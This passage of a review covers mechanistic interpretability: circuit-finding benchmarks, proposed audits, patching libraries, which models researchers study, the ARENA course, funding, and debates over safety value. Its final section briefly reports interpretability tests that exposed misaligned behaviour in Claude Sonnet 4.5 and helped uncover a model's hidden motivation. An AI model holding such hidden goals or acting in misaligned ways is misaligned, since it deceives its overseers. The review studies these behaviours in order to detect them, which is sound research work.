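The second and third rows differ only in what replaces the removed activations, yet on GPT-2 Small one score is almost ten times the other. The final scoring also used altered prompts, which probably raised the third row's score. Replacing activations with averages did slightly better on the known circuit, but one artificial model isn't enough to settle which approach is right. A circuit can behave like the model without containing the right connections.

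Nikankin and colleagues dropped connections whose scores changed sign between samples. This worked well in nearly every test, but not on the object-colour task with Llama. Brunello and colleagues traced whole paths through the model instead of single connections. Their method matched the best methods on GPT-2 Small but did little better than chance on Qwen, so testing it only on GPT-2 Small would have made it look much better than it is.

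Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of four existing methods and raised the best CPR from 2.30 to 2.43 on GPT-2 Small and from 1.63 to 1.88 on Qwen. They submitted results only for these two models, the smallest in the benchmark.

The other track tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that represents a given concept, by swapping that part between two runs and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions from labelled examples, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the activation's individual numbers, which agrees with the negative results on probing.

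In the shared task, one team improved on these results with non-linear maps, but the gain calls for caution. Lan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which Sutter and colleagues warn that this kind of causal test can become too permissive to be informative. Nanda had a similar worry about the non-linear probes on Othello-GPT.

### A proposal for continuous audits

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed a system of checks that continues after publication. Most of them work at the company Martian, and two, Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez, wrote the earlier study of addition. The system would start with a website where researchers post replications, failed experiments and objections beside the code and claims they concern. Users would discuss which checks are worth requiring and write those checks up as short guidelines that anyone can challenge. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent in biology,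 the MIAME standard, which lists what researchers must report about a microarray experiment.

The website would also record what each claim depends on, down to a particular plot or assumption in another paper. If someone disproved the assumption, the website would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. AI agents would help trace these connections and rerun code. People would check the agents' work, and the scores would only be suggestions.

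An imaginary audit illustrates the guidelines. Researchers claim to have found the components that a medical model uses to label a description of chest pain as urgent. The auditors check the data and the altered prompts, then reproduce the main plots. But the researchers measured only the probability of "urgent". When the auditors use the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", they find that several components have almost no effect or the opposite effect.

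For example, suppose the logits of "urgent", "not urgent" and an irrelevant word are all 0, so each has a probability of 33%. A patch that lowers only the irrelevant word's logit to −3 raises the probability of "urgent" to 49%, even though it is still no more likely than "not urgent". The audit would catch a real mistake, but experienced researchers already know to avoid it. A written guideline would mainly help newcomers and reviewers from other fields.

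Past cases suggest that such a system could also catch missing controls. One guideline is to run every method on a random network. If people had applied this to automated explanations from the start, they would have learned much sooner that features from random networks can score similarly to those from trained ones. The Othello-GPT study, however, would probably have passed, because it already included an untrained model and successful interventions. Its shortcoming was that it looked for black and white pieces instead of "mine" and "yours".

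The group-multiplication dispute falls between these cases. A guideline could have told researchers to test their method where the explanation must be false, but someone still had to think of using addition modulo 53 for that test. Méloux and colleagues also argue that several different circuits can match the same behaviour equally well, so agreement between tests does not always settle a dispute.

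The main difficulty is finding people to do the checking. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no active users yet and that checking small parts of papers brings little prestige. They hope that public profiles will let reviewers build a reputation, as programmers do on GitHub, and they plan surveys and workshops to test interest. The benchmark's shared task drew only four teams, even though it offered ready-made data, automatic scoring and a public ranking for new methods.

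Recording what each claim depends on could be useful even with few reviewers. When TransformerLens loaded a modified GPT-2 with the wrong normalisation constant, nobody had a list of the experiments that used that model and library version. With such a list, one person could start by rerunning only the affected experiments.

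## How the available tools steer the questions asked

A shared library affects research even when it has no bugs, because people tend to run the experiments it makes easy. This influence distorts research only if people run more of these experiments than their importance warrants.

This is hard to judge because choosing a cheap experiment is often sensible. In this made-up example, a researcher rates the importance of two questions and estimates the work each would take:

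| Question | Importance | Hours | Importance per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a model the library supports | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| About a model it doesn't support | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |
| The same, after someone adds the model | 3 | 8 | 0.375 |

With the current tools, the less important question is the better use of the researcher's time. This choice is distorted only in that 12 of the 20 hours needed for the more important question would go to writing missing code. If a hundred people avoid that question for this reason, a few days of programming by one person would change what all of them work on.

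### Where the costs differ

The most obvious difference is which models the tools can load. TransformerLens comes up in 11 of the first 234 problems in the Coda copy of Nanda's 2022 list, which rewords many of his entries. Problem 4.43 suggests studying T5 XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, but warns that TransformerLens doesn't support it and that readers should expect "major infrastructure pain". Nobody has signed up for the problem on Coda, but it also has a difficulty grade of C, so the missing support may not be the only reason.

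How much work a question takes also depends on which parts of a model have names in the library. Problem 6.38 is to compare a neuron's activations at three points, labelled "pre", "mid" and "post" as in TransformerLens, so a user of the library can start on it immediately.

Models that aren't transformers fit such names less well. Mamba, for example, carries information forward in a running state and has no attention heads. According to the TransformerLens project page, the library's support for Mamba is experimental, and its standard verification suite can't test these models because it has "transformer-shaped assumptions". The library has a function that converts part of Mamba-2's calculation into a matrix resembling attention weights. This makes it easy to ask how Mamba-2 resembles a transformer, but helps little with questions about what is unique to it.

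Some analyses take a single line of code because somebody has already written them. The task in each of problems 6.18 to 6.22 is to find one type of attention head automatically, such as induction heads or heads that translate between languages, with a bonus for adding the method to TransformerLens. Once the method is in the library, anyone can look for that type of head in a new model, but a type that nobody has named still takes weeks to discover. This could leave the field with many surveys of familiar types and few discoveries of new ones.

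Finally, some models come with components that would be too expensive for most people to train. Training Gemma Scope's autoencoders took Google DeepMind about 15% of the computing power it used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The company hoped the release would make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". The first set mainly covered base models, which are not trained as chat assistants. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that every base-model autoencoder in the second set has a counterpart for the chat version. Its release in December 2025 therefore made it less expensive to study how assistants behave.

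Training for beginners reinforces these differences. *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* makes learning TransformerLens a core goal and suggests loading GPT-2 Small as a bonus exercise. People who learn with a particular library and model have a reason to use both in their first project.

### One patch in three libraries

Other libraries make different experiments easy. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B, which continues "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". Replacing the residual stream at the last token of "Louvre", after the layer numbered 5, with the one at the last token of "Colosseum" in a similar sentence changes the model's answer to "Rome".

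In TransformerLens, the researcher runs the model on the Colosseum sentence, caches its activations, and attaches a function to `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` that inserts the saved vector when the model runs on the Louvre sentence. The same hook name works for GPT-2 and Llama. Until version 3, it did so because the library converted every model to one standard form, which required extra programming and made loading slower. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B, while three other libraries took 5 to 6 seconds. Patching took about a third of a second in all four.

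NNsight leaves the model's original code in place. The researcher runs both sentences together and writes the patch as an ordinary assignment:

`layer.output[0][1,base_tok,:] = layer.output[0][0,edit_tok,:]`

The right side selects the vector from the Colosseum sentence, which is number 0 in the batch, and the left side puts it into the Louvre sentence, number 1. This works on any network written in PyTorch (a standard machine-learning framework), including image models. But the layer names come from each model's code. The layer is `model.layers[5]` in Llama and `transformer.h[5]` in GPT-2, so a script for several model families needs a separate name for each.

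NNsight also collects the whole experiment before running any of it. A patch can only use values the model has already computed, so copying from a late layer into an early one takes two runs. The researcher can't look at a value partway through a run, though NNsight can check in advance that all the vectors have compatible sizes.

pyvene, a library from Stanford University and the Pr(Ai)²R Group, describes the patch in a configuration instead of code. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, specify the layer, the component and the type of change, then supply the two sentences and the token position. Researchers can save the configuration and share it with the altered model on Hugging Face, which helps others repeat the experiment. *MURANO* (2026), a newer framework, builds experiments from reusable parts for a similar purpose.

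| | TransformerLens | NNsight | pyvene |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to write the patch | Function at a named point | Assignment in Python | Configuration |
| Names of components | Same for every model | From the model's own code | Same for built-in model types |
| Harder to do | Study models unlike GPT | Use one script for many families | Use other model types, run large models efficiently |

pyvene also supports recurrent networks, which use the same component again for each token. An ordinary hook runs every time, so it changes every step. pyvene keeps count and changes only the chosen one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues say that earlier libraries with ordinary hooks couldn't do this.

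Pyvene can also train a patch, using distributed alignment search to learn which direction to swap. Geiger, one of pyvene's creators, had helped develop the method. Pyvene's creators used it on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, with sentences such as "Sarah walked because she", to find where the model represents gender. A probe could read the gender perfectly from almost every layer and position, but the trained patch changed the pronoun at far fewer places. Someone whose software made only probes easy to use might have concluded that the model uses gender information nearly everywhere, so a tool can affect the answers researchers reach as well as the questions they ask.

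TransformerLens moved closer to the other two in version 3, which also keeps each model's original code.

### Remote access to very large models

Researchers using these libraries still need access to hardware that can run the model. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models, needs several powerful machines. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps such models loaded on a shared computing cluster. When a researcher adds `remote=True` to an NNsight experiment, the software sends a description of the experiment to the cluster and returns only the requested results.

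NDIF saves time even for people who have the hardware to run a large model themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed 44 seconds to load Llama 3.1 70B on their own system and 2.0 seconds to patch it. With NDIF, setup took 0.7 seconds and the patch took 2.4 seconds, slightly longer because the request had to travel over the network.

On Petals, an earlier system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers, researchers who want to patch a model have to download activations, change them and send them back. NDIF avoids this by running the experiment on the cluster that hosts the model, so researchers can calculate a logit difference there and download one number.

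NDIF makes large models much cheaper to study, but users can study only the models its operators choose to host, which do not include closed models such as Claude. Requests also wait in a queue. In a test with 1 to 100 simultaneous users, the typical wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users.

### Which models people study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also examined 184 interpretability papers cited in a survey by Ferrando and colleagues. For each paper, they recorded the largest open-weight model and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40%, although more capable open models were available.

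The difference in size has grown too. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model researchers studied. By 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering difficulties are part of the reason, but they had an interest in this explanation because they had built a system to remove those difficulties. The survey also didn't record which software each paper used. It understates the use of small models, because a paper on both GPT-2 Small and Llama counts only as a paper on Llama.

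*Modelpedia* (2026) covers a wider field. It used a language model to collect 1,026 findings about AI models from papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 and 2025. The most studied language models were the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. Many of the findings concern closed GPT models, which no interpretability library can load, so researchers concentrate on a few popular models even without such tools. But the tools still limit what researchers can learn, since most findings based on altering a model or observing its internals came from open models.

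Nanda's list offers another way to look for concentration. This is how often some tasks, tools and models appear in its first 234 problems:

| Subject | Problems |
|---|---|
| The indirect-object task or its circuit | 28 |
| TransformerLens | 11 |
| GPT-2 Small, by name | 6 |
| GPT-Neo | 4 |
| Stanford's GPT-2 models | 3 |
| GPT-J | 2 |
| T5 XXL | 1 |

The first row includes all 11 problems grouped as extensions of the indirect-object paper. That paper was only weeks old when Nanda began publishing the list, yet it already accounted for one problem in eight. This suggests that a striking result influenced the list more than the library did, but the two influences are hard to separate because the paper came with code. In problem 2.18, on whether Stanford's models have the same circuit, Nanda writes that readers should be able to copy that code almost exactly.

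It is unclear how far Gemma Scope moved researchers from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2, because there seems to be no published yearly count of papers on each. Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope release with enabling research on hallucination, on finding secrets stored in a model and on training safer models. GPT-2 was still in use in May 2026, when *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* used it for patching experiments and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* returned to GPT-2 Small and the indirect-object task. The second paper cites TransformerLens, Bloom's autoencoders and Neuronpedia.

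### Other explanations

Small models would be popular even with perfect software, because they need little compute. Nanda's 2025 guide, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, describes the field as one that people can learn on their own with "modest compute". A student with a free online notebook can't run a 70-billion-parameter model, whichever library they use.

Earlier results also give people a reason to keep using the same model. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats a study by Ortu and colleagues of how models choose between a learned fact and a false statement in the prompt. It uses GPT-2 Small and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model because the original did, and adds Llama 3.1 8B to see whether the results hold more widely. All three came from TransformerLens, which probably made Llama easier to add but didn't determine the choice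 of the other two.

Mentors and reviewers also have preferences. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) links the heavy use of small models and simple tasks to the field's incentives. Many studies, for example, examine only the next token, although people normally use language models to write whole answers. Patching with a logit difference is limited in the same way. But pyvene can intervene at chosen steps while a model writes, so part of the software for studying longer answers has existed since 2024.

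These explanations predict different things:

| Main cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Software or trained components | Use of a model rises after it gets them, and rises less for similar models without them |
| Computing costs | People move to larger models when remote access becomes cheap |
| Earlier results | Replications stay with the original model, while studies of new topics vary |
| Mentors | Students of different mentors choose different models even when they use the same library |

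Gemma 3 offers a better test than Gemma 2. Gemma Scope came out about a month after Gemma 2, which left almost no time to see how much people would have used the model without it. Gemma 3 had been available for nine months before it got its autoencoders. Someone could compare its share of interpretability papers before and after that release with the share of a similar open model that had no comparable set:

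effect = (Gemma 3 after − Gemma 3 before) − (other model after − other model before)

If Gemma 3's share rose from 4% to 12% while the other model's rose from 6% to 9%, the estimated effect would be 8 minus 3, or 5 percentage points. The subtraction removes trends that affect both models, such as a general move away from GPT-2. TransformerLens 3 allows a similar comparison because it made many models available at once in April 2026.

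Even this wouldn't fully settle the direction of cause and effect, because developers often support the models that people already want. TransformerLens' developers say they will return to testing for Mamba-like models if a user asks for it or if hybrid models become a priority. Nanda's influence also complicates this, because a change in his interests could alter the tools and his students' topics at the same time.

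To show that people run too many experiments of one kind, someone would need to combine these counts with a measure of importance that doesn't depend on the tools. For example, they could ask experienced researchers to rank a set of questions by importance, without telling them which are easy to answer, and then compare the ranking with what people published.

### The case for sharing a few models

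Concentrating on a few models also has a benefit, because each study of a shared model can make the next one more valuable. Researchers have already described a circuit in GPT-2 Small, trained several sets of autoencoders on it and published a page for every feature, so a new study can compare them on the same activations. If ten groups had each chosen a different model, their results would be much harder to combine. *Modelpedia* is an attempt to collect findings under the model they describe, and such a catalogue is more useful when many people have studied the same model.

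The benefit depends on whether the findings apply to other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like. He compares the problem to psychology's long reliance on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

Trott tested one simple case, heads that attend to the preceding token. For each head *h* and a text of *n* tokens, he calculated

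R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σᵢ A(i, i−1)

where A(i, i−1) is the attention from token *i* to the one before it and the sum starts at the second token. A score of 0.8 means that 80% of the head's attention goes to the preceding token on average. He applied this to 36 Pythia models, made up of nine random seeds in each of four sizes, at 16 points in their training. In nearly all respects the timing was similar: such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, though somewhat earlier in larger models. Their position in the network varied much more. A claim about when these heads form is therefore safer to generalise than one about which layer contains them.

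This study also shows how a tool can steer research in a useful direction. Trott could ask how heads develop because the Pythia models come with different seeds and saved copies from throughout their training. He ran them all on a laptop. However, the models he compared were closely related, and his score measures only where a head attends, which doesn't prove what the head does.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tried to carry findings between less similar models. They ran the same unlabelled prompts through two models and fitted a matrix T that converts one model's residual stream into the other's:

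h_B ≈ T h_A

If T is a linear map from model A's activations to model B's, and adding a vector d to A's activations makes A refuse a request, then adding T d to B's activations should make B refuse too, because T(h_A + d) = T h_A + T d. The tests covered a refusal direction and two probes on 110 pairs of models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Success depended on the prompts used to fit T. A label-free score of how well those prompts covered the new task correlated with the results across more than 16,000 runs.

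If this holds up, a finding on a popular model becomes more valuable, since others can reuse it with only a few prompts. The evidence is limited to single directions, though, and a circuit has many parts that need to work together. All the models were also much larger than GPT-2 Small. Someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small still has to look for it again in a second model, and a standard set of names makes that easier. According to Problem 5.22 on Nanda's list, which is about how induction heads form during training, code for one of the library's small models should work on all of them.

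## Who did the work and what has lasted

A practical test of whether a contribution has lasted is whether people outside the original group still used it or built on it in 2025 or 2026. The table below gives the results for the seven cases and one set of teaching material.

| Contribution | Who made it, and with what help | Outside use in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (method, 2020) | A blogger | Anthropic refined it in 2026 |
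| Tuned lens (method, 2023) | EleutherAI, FAR AI and university researchers, with a cloud company's computing time | Anthropic adopted its idea of one map per layer |
| TransformerLens (software, 2022) | An independent researcher who had left Anthropic; later, software engineers with small grants | New papers run experiments with it |
| 200 open problems (list, 2022) | The same independent researcher | A few people signed up for problems |
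| Othello-GPT's linear board (finding, 2023) | The same researcher in a personal project, using a model that academics had released | A 2026 study extended the probes to illegal moves |
| Group multiplication (finding, 2023–24) | Independent researchers and EleutherAI members, some with grants or donated computing time | A 2026 paper on audits cites the dispute |
| Compact proofs (method, 2024) | A team with money from a non-profit | A 2025 paper uses them to assess explanations |
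| Sparse autoencoders for language models (method, 2023) | People on personal grants and in MATS, with credits from OpenAI | Google DeepMind released hundreds more |
| Autoencoders for GPT-2 Small (data, 2024) | A MATS participant with two mentors and donors' money | A 2026 paper on GPT-2 Small cites them |
| SAELens (software, 2024) | Two researchers, now within a small non-profit | Google's page for Gemma Scope 2 explains how to use it |
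| Neuronpedia (website, 2023) | A former Apple engineer, with his own savings and then grants | Anthropic publishes tools on it |
| ARENA (teaching material, 2023) | A small team with charitable grants | A separate two-week course teaches from it |

The evidence of use is weakest for the problem list, because people can sign up for a problem without working on it. The work on group multiplication is a borderline case, because a paper can cite the dispute over it as an example without using the results. The evidence is clearest for software and data, because users usually name the library or file they worked with.

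Continued use is a lenient test, because people can keep using a tool for research that leads nowhere. These cases are also well known partly because they lasted, so a fairer sample would include forgotten projects, such as the partial solution on Nanda's tracker that survives as a link to a personal Dropbox folder.

It is also hard to say who counts as an outsider. Google's page recommends SAELens, but Nanda and Conmy, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, had mentored one of the library's maintainers. Anthropic's use of the logit lens is better evidence that labs adopt outside work, because the method came from a blogger's forum post six years earlier.

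### The ARENA course

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a full-time course in London whose exercises anyone can study online. It helps keep several of the other contributions in use. O'Rourke and McDougall, who reported on its second run in 2023, based the curriculum on Jacob Hilton's deep-learning course and a bootcamp by Redwood Research. Much of the interpretability chapter, which took up 8 of the 24 teaching days, came from Nanda's open material.

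By June 2026 the ARENA course lasted five weeks, including one on transformers and interpretability. That week's listed topics included TransformerLens, induction heads, indirect object identification and sparse autoencoders, along with newer ones such as attribution graphs. New researchers therefore still learn the field through results from 2021 to 2023.

About 280 people applied for the autumn 2025 course, about 370 for the next one and 571 for the summer 2026 course. Each course takes fewer than 30 people, so many more probably use the material than attend. The course's Slack group already had over 300 members in 2023. SourcePulse's page on the code, *ARENA_3.0*, lists 1,102 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. Stars don't measure how many people finished the exercises.

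The 26 people who completed the summer 2026 course rated their confidence in finding circuits at 4.3 out of 10 before it and 7.9 after. They estimated that learning the week's material on their own would have taken them 2.4 weeks. Six had full-time jobs in AI safety by the end, but all six had received their offers before the course began.

A former participant and teaching assistant argues in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that the course mainly helps participants show their ability to other programmes. Its exercises have known answers and ready-made tests, whereas researchers have to decide what to try. The critic suspects that four people who won places on selective research programmes after ARBOx, a two-week version of the course, would have had a good chance without it.

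A member of ARENA's staff replied that this could equally show that a structured course makes people better applicants. In an unpublished analysis, ARENA found that attending made a difference for applicants close to the admission threshold, but the staff member conceded that the signal alone could explain that result. To separate the two effects, someone would have to test both groups' skills as well as compare their careers.

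O'Rourke and McDougall thought that so many newcomers chose interpretability partly because there was so much teaching material. In 2026 one participant asked whether the course should spend less time on interpretability, given the industry's changing priorities.

### Who paid, and where people went

Few of the contributions in the table came from people with no support. Computing power was rarely the main expense, since many of the experiments took minutes or hours on a single graphics card. The larger expense was people's time, which grants paid for. Contributors also relied on advice from mentors, some of whom worked at laboratories.

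Saphra and Wiegreffe name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute as sources of the millions of dollars that went into mechanistic interpretability. Some grants paid for training. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program* (2024) announces £245,895 for the ARENA course, and its 2025 page of the same title announces a further £817,200, or about $1 million. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — AI Safety Technical Program* lists another grant, of $223,569, to the company Conjecture for hosting the course.

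Meyer asked for $30,000 to manage TransformerLens, the library that the course teaches, for the rest of 2025. His request was about 3% of the 2025 training grant, though the two sums aren't directly comparable because a course has to pay staff and house its participants.

Several contributors have since joined laboratories or research institutes. The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues lists Nanda and Conmy at Google DeepMind, Chughtai at Apollo Research and Bloom at Decode Research. ARENA later listed Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute. McDougall, who founded ARENA, spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and now works at Google DeepMind. According to ARENA (2025), former participants have become engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the AI Security Institute, or started their own organisations.

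These examples suggest that open projects and courses help laboratories find staff. O'Rourke and McDougall report that recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked about promising participants right after the 2023 course. The examples don't show how many contributors found such jobs, because people who left the field rarely appear in author lists.

### What would have happened anyway

Researchers would almost certainly have applied sparse autoencoders to language models even without the open project. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had replicated Conjecture's experiment by the time Cunningham and Riggs published their version, and Anthropic released its own study of a language model the same year. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit that study with inspiring much of the later work. The open project's distinctive contribution was code that anyone could run while the research was still under way.

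Bloom released autoencoders for GPT-2 Small only about three months before Apollo Research released its set, so without them, people who wanted to study features in that model would not have had to wait long. But SAELens has remained useful as more autoencoders have been published.

TransformerLens probably made a bigger difference. Anthropic already had a similar tool, but only for its staff. The papers on NNsight and pyvene, two public alternatives, appeared in 2024, about two years after TransformerLens. Without TransformerLens, some researchers would have written their own code, but beginners would have found this much harder.

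The logit lens was also about two years ahead of similar work, if a 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues is a fair comparison. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the two together as examples of probes that reflect the model's own processing. Nanda's main results on Othello-GPT took only about 20 hours and used a model that others had released, so someone else could easily have made the same discovery.

Outsiders may have been hardest to replace in checking results. A laboratory had little practical reason to re-examine a published explanation of a toy network, but two more teams re-examined the one for group multiplication.

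### Earlier work the community overlooked

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that mechanistic interpretability moved from image models to language models without engaging the people who already studied them. Academics in natural language processing had published such research since at least 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the field's main conference gave interpretability its own track in 2020. These are some of the precedents Saphra and Wiegreffe describe:

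| Topic in mechanistic interpretability | Earlier research on language |
|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting vectors to change meaning | Arithmetic with word vectors, 2013 |
| Probes | Tests for linguistic information in networks, from 2016 |
| Neurons for single concepts | Studies of sentiment and syntax, from 2017 |
| Sparse features | Sparse representations of language, from 2018 |
| Attention heads with recognisable roles | Studies of syntax in BERT, a language model, 2019 |
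| Activation patching | Studies by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues, 2020 |

In a 2022 guide, Nanda credited activation patching to a paper on editing facts in language models, though the technique was older. Nanda classed the technique, but not the paper that used it, as mechanistic. Popular tutorials also began their history of the field in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers were unlikely to find the older work.

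Academics had learned by 2019 that probes need checks against random vectors, but because that work was neglected, researchers later had to learn a similar lesson about sparse autoencoders. At least some researchers had noticed the earlier warning, since the original Othello-GPT study included an untrained model for comparison.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newer community with bringing energy, money and popularity to the whole subject. They say that research on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of single heads by explaining how pairs of heads work together. Part of the separation was deliberate, because some people concerned about AI safety opposed publishing results that might speed up dangerous capabilities. The language-processing conferences had also discouraged some researchers by restricting preprints, but have since dropped those restrictions.

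In 2023 Nanda acknowledged on a BlackboxNLP panel that the mechanistic interpretability community had made little effort to publish in specialised language-processing venues. His follow-up on Othello-GPT appeared at that year's workshop. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the workshop's founders, had publicly criticised a 2023 paper for ignoring about five years of relevant research. Two years later he helped report the results of BlackboxNLP's circuit-finding competition, so the two communities now share at least some of their work.

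### Whether the research makes AI safer

People who care about AI safety have also questioned the field. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* describes how its writer presented the subject and then could not answer a listener who asked what the point was. The post acknowledges that most research in the field was not yet meant to be useful.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make a broader case against the field in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. A large model's parameters fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of the detail, which may include rare situations in which the model behaves dangerously.

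Hendrycks and Hiscott also consider the field's record poor. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task, but these components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. They also cite a neuron in BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tested it on another dataset, and Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that funders should spend less on the field, though they don't want all such research to stop.

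Some of this evidence is less relevant. They count the failure of saliency maps against the field, although Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish his work from those maps. Their newsletter also stated that Google DeepMind had given lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole, but the website's version correctly limits this to sparse autoencoders.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Its methods overlap with the probes and steering vectors that Nanda recommends to beginners, so part of the disagreement is about which methods count as mechanistic. Belinkov's complaint about ignoring earlier research was about a paper on representations that Hendrycks co-wrote.

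Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends the field by arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and test. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it is only an assumption that a model's reasoning follows steps a person could understand. The evidence is mixed even for tiny networks. In Jaburi's earlier work on group multiplication, the unified account guaranteed high accuracy for only about half of those trained on the group S5.

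Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently argued for more interpretability research. Some of the benefits he describes don't depend on making AI safer. For example, researchers could learn biology from models that predict DNA and protein sequences, or better judge whether an AI system is sentient.

Later results count against the claim that interpretability has produced almost no benefits. Applying a steering vector to Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed misaligned behaviour, though the vector may have partly caused it, and natural language autoencoders sometimes helped an AI agent find a model's hidden motivation. Anthropic ran both tests on its own models, and neither required fully explaining a circuit. The results therefore support looking inside models for safety purposes, but do little to justify full reverse engineering, which Google DeepMind's team gave up as a goal in December 2025.

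Funders' views of the field matter most to independent researchers, who have no laboratory salary to fall back on. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that some funding could disappear if the safety community turned away from the field.
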